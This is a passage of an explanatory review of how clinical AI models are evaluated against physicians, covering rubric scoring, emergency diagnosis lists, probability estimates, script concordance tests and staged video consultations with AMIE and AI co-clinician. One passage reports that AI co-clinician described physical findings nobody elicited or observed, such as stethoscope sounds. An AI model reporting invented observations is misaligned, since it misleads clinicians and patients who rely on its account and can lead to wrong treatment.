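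GPT-4's score is a further reason to doubt that the rubric alone explains o1-preview's high score. GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same five cases under the same additive rubric, so language models don't all get high scores just by answering at length. But o1-preview may have written longer answers than GPT-4, and a fair test would compare answers of similar length.

Li's second objection is that five of the six experiments compared the AI with physicians from earlier studies. He is right about that, but wrong that those physicians had answered different cases. The management experiment used the same cases and rubrics, but new graders marked the AI's answers. These answers were not mixed with physicians' answers, so the graders presumably knew that an AI had written them. More lenient grading could explain part of the gap, but probably not 38 points, the low end of the estimate.

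The scores probably mean that o1-preview's answers contained far more of what the experts had listed. This is useful because a doctor can skim such an answer for something they forgot. But the higher score doesn't show that o1-preview would have treated the five patients better. The physicians' low score is also weak evidence of incompetence, for the same reason as in the Chinese benchmark where physicians' own answers met 34% of the items.

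Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, claims less than the management scores might suggest. In an interview with Narang (2026), published in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he described the study as validating the models' diagnostic performance on real clinical data and said that deploying such a model would not by itself improve patient care. He didn't address Li's objections in the interview.

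### The emergency department comparison

The emergency experiment avoids most of these problems. According to the preprint, the researchers took a random sample of patients whom a Boston hospital admitted from its emergency department over two weeks. They extracted the records from three points: nurse triage, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two specialists in internal medicine and two AI models, o1 and GPT-4o, read the same text and listed possible diagnoses. Software then put all the lists into the same format and cut them to five entries.

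Two other physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits, then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how many of the 76 patients had a list that included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
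| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Li calls this the study's strongest work, and his critique does little to weaken it. The physicians answered for this study rather than an earlier one, and the same graders marked the physicians' and the AI's lists. The cap on list length limits the advantage of listing more diagnoses, but may not remove it entirely, since a physician could list two while a model listed all five. The blinding was also imperfect. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and named the source correctly for 15.2%, so most of this grader's guesses were apparently right. Those lists are too few to explain the AI's lead at triage.

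Li emphasizes that the AI's lead shrank as information accumulated. By the time patients were admitted, the differences were no longer statistically significant. He concludes that the AI was better when information was scarce and equivalent to the physicians when it was plentiful. But only physician 1 nearly caught up. Physician 2 was still nine patients behind at admission, and a non-significant difference among 76 patients doesn't establish that the AI and the physicians performed equally well.

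The scores may also have converged simply because, by the time of admission, the records included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The AI and both physicians could read what those doctors already suspected, which would bring their scores together regardless of their own diagnostic skill. For the same reason, the 81.6% doesn't show how well o1 would have diagnosed these patients from symptoms and test results alone.

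These scores are also generous because the scale gives full marks for the right diagnosis anywhere in the model's list, even if it isn't first. Li describes the 67.1% as the share of patients whose diagnosis o1 put first, but it is the share whose diagnosis was on the list at all. In one of the journal puzzles, the model received 5 out of 5 for a patient infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*, although it named anthrax as the most likely cause and put the right infection third. Across all 143 puzzles, the correct diagnosis was on the model's list 78.3% of the time but first only 52% of the time.

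The order of the list may not matter to a doctor who uses it as a second opinion, since even the third entry can remind them of a possible diagnosis, but it matters a great deal to someone who acts on the first entry. If a person with a tight chest is having a heart attack, a list that puts indigestion first and a heart attack third earns full marks, yet it could lead to very different care from a list in the opposite order.

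Every patient in the sample was ill enough for the hospital to admit, so the experiment can't show whether the AI would raise too many alarms about people with minor problems. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern how urgently to see someone, where to send them and what to do at once, rather than the exact diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro criticised the press release for describing the task as emergency room decisions. Wei Xing, another commentator there, noted that the study doesn't analyse which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be scattered or concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

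### Revising a diagnosis

A correct diagnosis doesn't show how a model will respond to the next test result. In the probability cases, o1-preview estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test. Brodeur and colleagues compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges that an expert panel drew from published research. The preprint gives these median estimates after a positive test.

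| Disease | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

For breast cancer and cardiac ischaemia, o1-preview's estimates were much closer to the evidence than the clinicians' were, but its estimate for urinary infection was further off than theirs. Under the 10% treatment threshold from the earlier example, that error would change treatment. A doctor who trusted the reference range would withhold antibiotics, while one who trusted the model would treat someone who probably has no infection. Comparing the model with clinicians would largely hide this error, because most of them made the same mistake.

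Medical educators test revision more directly with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or a plan and then adds one new fact. The candidate says how the fact changes the proposal's likelihood or merit, usually on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). There is no single correct answer. A panel of experts answers the same question, and a candidate's credit for choosing option *k* is commonly

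$$\text{credit}(k) = \frac{n_k}{n_{\max}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of panel members who chose that option and $n_{\max}$ is the number who chose the most popular one. Suppose the proposed diagnosis is a heart attack, and the new fact is that pressing on the chest makes the pain worse. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. The scoring thus allows for reasonable disagreement.

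Liam McCoy, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, and his colleagues turned this format into a test for AI. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. It also reports results from 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. The published version tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8%, according to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

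o1-preview, which did so well in the *Science* study, scored only 58.2% here, below the older GPT-4o at 63.9%. So a model's rank depends on which part of the reasoning a test examines. Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning chose the extreme answers too often and rarely answered that a new fact changed nothing. In the chest-pain example, such a model might treat the tender chest as proof of a strained muscle, even though someone having a heart attack can also have a tender chest.

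However, a model can agree with a panel and still be wrong. The typical clinician put the chance of cardiac ischaemia at 70% after a positive test, but research supports at most 11%. A panel that overestimated in the same way would expect a large shift in belief and would mark down a model that correctly made a small one. The models' lower scores may therefore reflect some of the experts' errors as well as the models' own. Even so, o1-preview raised its estimate of the chance of urinary infection from 15% to 90% when the evidence supported almost no change, which is the kind of overreaction that the script test found.

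A newer benchmark, *ER-Reason* (2025), applies the format to emergency cases in which several facts arrive one at a time. It relies on only three emergency physicians, so one unusual opinion can considerably change an answer's score.

Features of the record that shouldn't matter can also affect models' answers. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a study of 2,400 real patient cases in which models' performance depended on how much information they received and in what order. A doctor should reach the same conclusion whether they learn about a patient's arm pain before or after the chest tightness.

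### Scoring each step separately

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from a medical manual and scored each stage of a case separately. The models listed possible diagnoses, chose tests, named the final diagnosis, planned treatment and answered some other questions. They did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

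That failure rate includes every answer that missed a right option or included a wrong one, even if the rest of the answer was correct. If a question had ten options and a model judged each correctly 85% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and so fail about 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues' statistical analysis gives a better idea of the gap. It estimates that accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on the lists than on final diagnoses.

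Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model also fails if it lists too many diagnoses. This strict scoring may explain why they rate models' diagnostic lists poorly while Brodeur and colleagues rate them highly. Brodeur and colleagues give full credit to a list with one right diagnosis and several wrong ones, whereas Rao and colleagues withhold full credit for a single wrong option. Rao and colleagues didn't test any clinicians, so their study doesn't show whether doctors would have done better. They left optional reasoning settings switched off, which probably lowered some scores.

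To reward models that do well at every stage, Rao and colleagues draw each model's five accuracies on the axes of a radar chart and measure the area inside. The area consists of five triangles, so the score works out as

$$\frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

where $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the accuracies, each between 0 and 1. They report that this separates models more clearly than plain accuracy, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. But a model with the same accuracy *a* at every stage scores *a*², so that range would become 0.66 to 0.81 through squaring alone. The new scores run from 0.64 to 0.78 and rank the models almost identically. The result also depends on the order of the axes. A model with accuracies of 0.5 on two stages and 1 on the other three scores 0.65 if the weak stages are neighbours on the chart and 0.60 if they are not. The separate accuracies are more informative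 than the combined score.

The high final-diagnosis scores also need careful interpretation, because a written case supplies test results whether or not the model would have ordered the tests. With a real patient, a model that didn't ask for an electrocardiogram wouldn't have one to interpret.

Results from other exams suggest a similar gap between knowing facts and using them. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, but on questions that described a patient, the best model scored up to 25 points lower than the chief physician. This comparison is with one senior doctor, so it can't show how models compare with specialists in general.

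### When several plans are defensible

Scoring a treatment plan is harder because, as Jiang and colleagues note in their review of reasoning rubrics, there is often more than one defensible choice. A rubric that credits only the experts' preferred plan will mark some good decisions as errors. But if the rubric credits every defensible step, an answer can earn points for several plans without committing to any of them.

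The St. Gallen expert panel, a group of breast cancer specialists, votes on difficult treatment questions. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models' answers with the 2025 panel's. The models' first choice matched the panel's 54% to 64% of the time, rising to 77% to 89% when their second choice also counted. The first-choice figure probably understates how often the models' advice was acceptable, since the experts chose these questions because the answers were unclear. Counting second choices inflates agreement, because two random guesses on a question with three options would include the panel's answer two thirds of the time.

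Evaluators can instead ask a clinician whether the whole plan would be acceptable care. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan did this in *ClinEdge* in October 2026 with 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics and almost all with an X-ray or other scan. They tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A surgeon passed or failed each answer by comparing it with what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade. Of the 224 answers, 47 (21%) passed.

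These systems are much newer than o1, although their developers have since released successors. The low pass rate shows that recent models can give advice that is confident and well written but unacceptable. It doesn't mean that they fail four patients in five, because the clinicians selected each case for a feature they expected to mislead an AI. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed the same second fracture, so asking a different company's chatbot for a second opinion would not have helped that patient.

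The surgeon also rated the free-text answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, reasoning, thoroughness and clinical relevance. Sharma and colleagues claim that these ratings and the verdicts measure different things. Their main example is DeepSeek Vision, which had one of the higher accuracy ratings but tied for the fewest passes. The published figures support this claim only weakly. Across the seven systems, the correlation between overall quality and the number of free-text passes is about 0.7, and the two systems with the most passes also had the highest overall quality. DeepSeek had the lowest overall quality, and that score was below all four of its component ratings. A weighted average can't be lower than all of its parts if it covers the same answers, so the accuracy rating must come from a different set of answers and is not a sound basis for a contrast with the number of passes.

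Six scenarios appeared as both multiple-choice and free-text questions about the same patient and scan. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed in one format and failed in the other. For one patient with a worn neck, only one system passed the multiple-choice version, but all seven passed in free text. A single result could easily mislead a reader about whether a system can manage that patient. It is unclear how much of this comes from the format, because models' answers also vary when the same question is repeated. Repeating each question in the same format would show how many verdicts change without a change of format.

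### Written reasoning and actual reasoning

Grading the explanation seems a natural solution, because a correct answer can be a lucky guess and a defensible plan can look wrong. For the simulated encounters in the *Science* study, graders used a ten-point scale called R-IDEA, which assesses how well a doctor's note summarises the case, lists and explains possible diagnoses, and considers alternatives. The model got a perfect score on 78 of its 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents.

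On the same cases, the model was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In a quarter of the cases, it listed no more than 62% of them. So the model could write excellent reasoning while its coverage of dangerous diagnoses was fairly ordinary, at least at the triage stage. The scale was designed for hospital notes, in which a busy senior doctor may write little about a conclusion that took much thought.

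*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) distinguishes the reasoning that a response expresses from the process that produced it. A language model learns to write explanations that resemble the ones people write, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. For example, a model could diagnose a heart attack from a tight chest and an aching arm by association, because the two symptoms so often appear together in descriptions of heart attacks. If it then added a sound explanation about blocked arteries, graders would rightly give that explanation full marks. But the association might fail if the next patient has nausea and a sore jaw, which can also signal a heart attack, whereas an understanding of the mechanism would not.

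Asking the model how it reached its answer doesn't solve this. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which models often mispredicted how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. A better test is to change the case and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the model says the aching arm was decisive, researchers can delete the arm pain and ask again. If the diagnosis stays the same, that suggests the explanation overstated the arm pain's importance, although the tight chest may have been enough by itself. Researchers can get clearer evidence by changing a detail the explanation never mentions, such as the patient's name. If that repeatedly changes the diagnosis, the explanation left out something that affected the answer. In their earlier review, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that tested explanations by changing cases this way, and it used multiple-choice questions.

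Doctors' explanations can also be after-the-fact justifications, and medical schools grade them anyway. A written explanation is useful however it was produced, because a physician can check whether the patient's findings support its conclusion. But the physician can check only the facts that the explanation includes. If a model ignores a falling blood pressure and writes a persuasive case for indigestion, someone who reads only the explanation cannot notice the omission.

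## What do standardised examinations show, for clinicians and for AI?

A written case gives the candidate the facts, but in a staged consultation the candidate has to obtain them by talking to someone, which is much closer to a doctor's daily work. Medical schools have examined students this way for decades, and since 2024 Google has published several studies in which AI systems took similar examinations. Research on clinicians gives some idea of how much we can conclude from such results.

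### What examiners gain and give up by standardising

Suppose a supervisor marks two students in an emergency department. The first sees a man who describes his tight chest clearly, while the second sees a frightened man with three other illnesses who can barely explain what is wrong. If the first student does better, the supervisor can't tell whether she was more skilled or had an easier patient. Examiners solve this with standardised patients, people trained to present the same complaint in the same way to every candidate, which makes the examination fair and the scores comparable. The examiners also know the right answer because whoever wrote the case chose the diagnosis, whereas the cause of a real patient's pain may never be known for certain.

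For *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) built 20 such cases for video calls. Each script fixed the diagnosis, its severity, the facts the patient offered at the start and those revealed only on request. In the chest-pain case, for example, the actor might mention the aching arm only if the candidate asked whether the pain spreads. The team then rehearsed the cases to remove accidental clues and ensure that a reasonable history and remote examination could uncover every essential finding.

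That last step makes the test fair, but it also guarantees that each case has a solution the candidate can reach in one conversation. This isn't guaranteed with real patients, many of whom have nothing seriously wrong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they included no patients whose symptoms had passed and left no disease to find, so their study can't measure how often a system would raise a false alarm about such people.

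### Miller's pyramid

The medical educator George Miller arranged the ways of testing a clinician in a four-level pyramid in *The Assessment of Clinical Skills/Competence/Performance* (1990). The table applies the pyramid to chest pain and adds the nearest equivalents for AI.

| Level | What the clinician does | Nearest test for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Lists the signs of a heart attack | Factual exam questions |
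| Knows how | Explains what to do for a described patient | Written cases, most HealthBench conversations |
| Shows how | Manages an actor with chest pain while an examiner watches | Consultations with actors |
| Does | Manages real patients on an ordinary working day | Studies in clinics |

Miller argued that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the level above. A student can explain how to ask about chest pain and still interrupt the patient before he mentions the pain in his arm.

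The levels fit AI less neatly. When a chatbot answers a HealthBench message, it produces the same kind of text it would send to a real person, so in one sense it is already "doing". It also doesn't get tired or have other patients waiting, which removes some of the reasons a doctor might do worse in practice than in an examination. But a system that performs well with an actor may still do much worse with a real person who is confused, embarrassed or in a hurry.

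### Do clinicians practise as they perform in examinations?

Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues tested this in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991). They sent standardised patients to the surgeries of 36 Dutch general practitioners, who did not know which of their patients were actors. The doctors also saw standardised patients with the same kinds of complaint in an examination. The doctors did more of what the scoring protocol required when they knew they were being tested, and their examination scores hardly predicted their scores in practice. The relationship was stronger when the researchers took consultation time into account.

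The complaints were similar in both settings, so a lack of knowledge about particular diseases probably doesn't explain the gap. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation. A doctor who skips six questions in a busy surgery may know all six and judge that this patient doesn't need them. Rethans and colleagues concluded that competence, what a doctor can do, and performance, what a doctor does, are separate constructs. Their study was small, but its findings are still a serious problem for anyone who treats an examination as a sample of ordinary work.

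A much larger Canadian study was more favourable to examinations. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who had taken the examination between 1993 and 1996, and counted the complaints that regulators in Ontario and Quebec retained after investigation. Of these doctors, 17.1% had at least one such complaint. A communication score two standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from an average candidate to one near the bottom, was associated with a 38% higher complaint rate. The communication score still helped to predict complaints after the researchers accounted for doctors' decision-making scores on a written examination.

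This is evidence that the scores predict complaints, but it is little help in judging any one doctor. There were about three retained complaints per 100 doctors each year, so a 38% increase means roughly four instead of three. Most doctors with poor scores never had a complaint. Complaints are also a narrow measure of care, because a patient may never find out that a polite doctor missed a diagnosis. But the study could include only people who went on to practise, which probably made the examination look less predictive than it was.

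The two findings are compatible because a relationship too weak to detect in 36 doctors can be clear in several thousand. Such a relationship can help a regulator decide whom to license, even if it can't predict how a particular doctor will treat the next patient with chest pain.

Shah and colleagues note that doctors perform closer to their best when they know they are being assessed than they do in routine consultations. A staged comparison may therefore compare an AI with better care than most patients receive. An AI that falls slightly short of doctors in such a test might still match their everyday work, though the test can't establish that.

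### How many cases are enough?

In the 1970s, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka watched physicians work through simulated cases and found that success on one case only weakly predicted success on the next. Their book *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) made this a central problem for medical examiners, who call it case specificity. The finding makes sense if diagnosis depends heavily on knowledge of particular diseases. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people with heart disease may recognise unstable angina at once but be unable to diagnose an unusual rash.

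Examiners deal with case specificity by using many stations. To see how many they need, suppose that a share *r* of the variation in candidates' scores at a station reflects general skill, and the rest is specific to that station. Adding up *n* stations multiplies the variance due to general skill by $n^2$, because the same skill contributes every time. It multiplies the remaining variance by only *n*, because good and bad luck at different stations partly cancel out. The reliability of the total is therefore

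$$R_n = \frac{n^2 r}{n^2 r + n(1-r)} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If a single station has a reliability of 0.20, fifteen stations have a combined reliability of 15 × 0.20 / (1 + 14 × 0.20) = 3/3.8, or about 0.79.

| Stations | Reliability | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 0.56 | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 15 | 0.79 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 36 | 0.90 | 6 hours |
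| 100 | 0.96 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The gains from adding stations shrink quickly, so few schools would ask students to sit 36. An AI can sit a hundred, but the stations still require paid actors and raters.

The formula describes how well an examination separates candidates who differ from one another, so it doesn't apply directly to a study of one AI. But AI performance also varies from case to case. Shah and colleagues compared their system with physicians on seven areas of skill in each of 20 cases, a total of 140 comparisons. The physicians did better in 72, the AI in 19, and they tied in 49. An evaluator who saw only a few of those 19 comparisons could have concluded that the AI was better than the physicians.

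Adding cases also can't correct a fault that all the cases share. If every actor answers honestly, a hundred actors reveal no more than ten about how a system would cope with a patient who hides how much he drinks. In Kane's terms, extra stations support generalisation to other stations of the same kind, but extrapolation to patients needs separate evidence.

### AMIE and the text-chat examinations

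Sun and colleagues favour practical assessments of medical AI partly because these have no standard answers that a model could have memorised. Their main example is Google's system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer).

The first large study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), used 149 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Actors consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors rated the conversations, and specialist physicians graded the history-taking, diagnosis, management and communication. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the primary care physicians. The specialists rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors on 24 of 26.

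The main limitation, which Tu and colleagues state prominently, is that doctors rarely consult by live text chat. Typing suits a language model but deprives physicians of much of what they normally rely on, such as a patient's breathing or tone of voice. AMIE did better than the physicians in this form of consultation, but the study can't show which would do better in person.

AMIE's training also resembled the examination. It practised on simulated dialogues in which the same model played the doctor, the patient and a moderator. The simulated patient had instructions to answer honestly. Another copy of the model, which was given the diagnosis, criticised the doctor's replies for lapses in empathy, repetitive questions and failure to work towards the right answer. In the examination, actors also answered from a script, and specialists also graded empathy and diagnosis. Medical students practise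 for their examinations in much the same way, so this isn't cheating, but the test was closer to AMIE's training than a clinic would have been.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) kept the design and added skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents, which actors could send during the chat. These came with the scenarios, so the actors did not have to photograph a rash in poor light or find an old test result.

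### Two examinations with video and voice

In 2026 Google tested two systems that could see and hear the patient. Shah and colleagues evaluated the first, AI co-clinician, in 20 scenarios. Ten internal medicine residents played the patients and marked the consultations. They consulted AI co-clinician, a version without its planning component, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a pool of three primary care physicians, with 30 consultations for each of the four. The residents never saw a face, but they knew when they were talking to a physician.

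The physicians did better overall, scoring 85% on rubrics written for each case. AI co-clinician matched them on triage, where both scored 92%, but it found only 67% of the warning signs listed in the rubrics, compared with 87% for the physicians. It failed to ask a patient with depression about self-harm. It also told a patient with a muscle disorder to "follow my finger", which was impossible because the system had no finger. Shah and colleagues describe the system as statistically non-inferior in communication, where it scored 75% and the physicians 92%. That description is generous, given the 17-point gap and the sample of only 30 consultations per group.

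One case shows that good advice can score poorly on a rubric. For a patient with unstable angina, chest pain that can precede a heart attack, the AI routinely ended the call early and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room. Shah and colleagues list this as a failure because the AI wouldn't name the next tests, such as a heart tracing and repeated blood tests. A physician would be right to want them, but for a person at home, getting to hospital is much more urgent than hearing which tests will happen there.

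The second study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), was considerably larger and tested a newer version of AMIE. It used 100 scenarios and 15 professional actors. Ten physicians consulted by video, as did AMIE, which also saw every case by text chat. A separate panel of 20 physicians graded the recordings, partly against a 20-point rubric for each scenario. AMIE scored 83% on these rubrics and the physicians 68%. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. When a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top three counted, the figures were 98% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant. Consultations took about nine minutes in both groups.

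Physicians clearly outperformed the AI in the May study, but the AI clearly outperformed them in the August study. The newer system is probably better, since it replies much faster and has an added component that checks the video for clinical signs. But the scores on the three skills for which both papers give figures suggest that a better system explains only part of the reversal.

| Share of rubric points | AI co-clinician | Physicians, same study | AMIE (video) | Physicians, same study |
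|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| Treatment | 69% | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 75% | 92% | 85% | 68% |

The AI's scores are 10 to 23 points higher in the later study, while the physicians' scores are 21 to 26 points lower. On all three skills, the physicians' lower scores account for more than half of the reversal. The later study used different physicians, cases, rubrics and raters, any of which could have lowered the physicians' scores. If its rubrics were harder, the AI improved by more than the raw figures suggest. If its physicians were weaker or less used to video, the AI's lead partly reflects whom Nagda and colleagues recruited. The earlier study had only three physicians, all at academic hospitals, while the later one had ten, with an average of four and a half years' experience after residency. Whether an AI performs "at the level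 of physicians" therefore depends a good deal on which physicians took the test.

Physical examination accounts for about a third of AMIE's 15-point lead if the rubric's five areas carry equal weight, an assumption that reproduces the published totals to within a point. AMIE regularly guided patients through movements and self-examination, while the physicians often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from in-person practice, where they can examine patients by hand. They also say that further research must establish whether these remote manoeuvres are necessary and how much they add to diagnosis. Until then, it is unclear how many of those points reflect better care rather than thoroughness for its own sake, a problem that medical examiners know from checklists.

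The text version of AMIE strengthens this doubt. It could neither see nor hear the patient, yet it scored 75% on the same rubrics, 7 points above the physicians who could do both, and it diagnosed about as accurately as the video version. Nagda and colleagues explain that they didn't design the scenarios to be impossible to diagnose by text, and that history alone settles most outpatient diagnoses. The examination is therefore good evidence that AMIE asks sensible questions and draws sound conclusions from the answers, but weaker evidence that it can use what it sees.

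Other tests in the same paper point to specific weaknesses. On short clips, marked by an AI grader, AMIE scored 3% at recognising nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes, and 24% on tremor. The main examination, in which AMIE did well, included only signs that actors can perform. Few actors can produce nystagmus on request, so the examination was unlikely to test some of the things AMIE does worst. It also left out skin disease, children and hospital inpatients.

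Grading was also not fully blind. Nagda and colleagues asked physicians to turn off their cameras to match AMIE, which has no face, but AMIE was still identifiable by its synthetic voice. Turning off the cameras may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage, since they normally build trust partly through facial expression. The diagnoses came from a questionnaire after the call, for which AMIE combined several drafts, so the 91% reflects a consultation followed by an unhurried write-up. Nagda and colleagues say the system isn't ready for use with real patients.

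Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported physical findings that nobody had elicited or observed, including sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. It seems to have inferred them from the way the case was going, a failure that Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion". This would be especially hard to catch in a staged case. An author who writes a typical case of pneumonia gives it the typical findings, so an invented finding will often match the script. A rater who checks only whether the AI mentioned the correct finding might even award a point for it. In a real patient, the invented finding may be wrong and could lead to the wrong treatment. Shah and colleagues recommend that AI systems state separately what they observed, what the patient reported and what they inferred.

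### What the setting supplies and removes

All of these studies share some features that follow from staging a consultation. The table shows what they mean for someone with chest pain.

| In the examination | With a real patient |
|---|---|
| The actor cooperates and answers as the script directs | The patient may play down the pain, misunderstand a question or hang up |
| The script contains the facts that matter, and good questions reveal them | The patient may have forgotten them, or bury them among irrelevant ones |
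| There is one visit | The doctor can order tests, wait, and see the patient again |
| Nobody can touch the patient | In a clinic, someone can take a pulse, listen to the heart and record a tracing |
| A mistake costs points | A mistake can cost the patient's life, and the doctor answers for it |

These features help the AI in some ways and handicap it in others. The ban on touching the patient stops physicians from using a major skill that a chatbot doesn't have. The single-visit format penalises a doctor who would sensibly wait two days to see whether a symptom passes, and it rewards a candidate who covers everything at once. But it also prevents the AI from using its memory of earlier visits, which Shah and colleagues think could become one of its advantages.

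Having a cooperative patient more clearly helps the AI. In the study of AI co-clinician, the patients were doctors in training. Shah and colleagues accept that these patients would have followed instructions for a physical examination very precisely and probably used the right clinical vocabulary. Even professional actors sometimes got the movements wrong. One patient in the AMIE study moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not notice. Such mistakes are presumably more common among people who are in pain and are hearing the instructions for the first time.

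Actors may also be easier to please than real patients. Shah and colleagues cite a trial in which real patients rated a chatbot's empathy considerably lower than actors had. A man with chest pain who thinks he is dying may not be able to appreciate a calm, complete explanation the way an actor playing him can.

Staged consultations can also hide technical failures. Shah and colleagues repeated a few consultations in which the AI had timed out or stopped. Repeating them is reasonable if the aim is to measure clinical skill, but a real patient with chest pain whose call drops gets no advice.

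### When an examination suits people but not AI

A score that shows readiness in a doctor may not show it in an AI, as the first section explained. Examiners expect people who succeed on hard questions to succeed on easy ones, because nobody gets through medical training by learning only the difficult parts. If different questions are hard for an AI, a high score doesn't justify the same expectation.

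Spain uses parallel multiple-choice examinations to select medical, nursing, psychology and pharmacy graduates for specialty training. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions Specialty-Access Examinations* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from January 2026. The models ran in 12 configurations, which varied the instructions and, for GPT-5.2, the amount of reasoning. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly.

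For 828 of the questions, García-Hidalgo compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of AI configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups. A correlation below 1 was expected, because 80.7% of these questions were answered correctly by all 12 configurations, and the models' results can't rank those questions by difficulty. García-Hidalgo allowed for this with a simulation in which the models differed from the humans only in being stronger candidates on the same scale of ability. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63, well above the 0.40 observed. The models therefore seem to differ from human candidates in which questions are hard for them, as well as in overall ability.

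Superficial clues in the questions can't explain a score near 95%. A program that used only such clues got 34.4% right, about the same as always choosing the longest option. When the models made mistakes, they chose the wrong answer most popular with humans no more often than expected from a baseline based on each option's plausibility. García-Hidalgo concludes that the models' scores are not equivalent evidence of human competence, but that this doesn't invalidate the examinations for human candidates. The results come from one year's exam papers, with a single run of each configuration.

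An employer who hears that a graduate scored 94.8% can guess that the mistakes were mostly on obscure points, but with an AI the employer would have to look at the mistakes. Sun and colleagues describe one way to study AI abilities without assuming that they are organised like people's. Researchers looked at whether models that did well on one of 27 language tasks also tended to do well on others, and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation. A medical school would be unlikely to use these factors to describe how its students differ.

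The same problem affects staged consultations. When the physicians in Shah and colleagues' study were less sure of a condition, they spoke less fluently. AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even as it left out important questions. Examiners who are used to students learn to treat hesitation as a sign of weak knowledge and to relax when a candidate sounds assured, a habit that could easily mislead them when they assess an AI. Shah and colleagues therefore warn against relying too heavily on broad ratings developed for medical students. In their study, when a second actor repeated a case, total scores on the case-specific rubrics ranked the physicians and AI systems very similarly, but ratings of how well the candidate addressed the patient's concerns showed no agreement.

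### Stress tests

Evaluators can also change a test to investigate how a model reaches its answers. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with six models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question came from one of two medical journals and paired a short case with an image, such as a scan or a photograph of skin.

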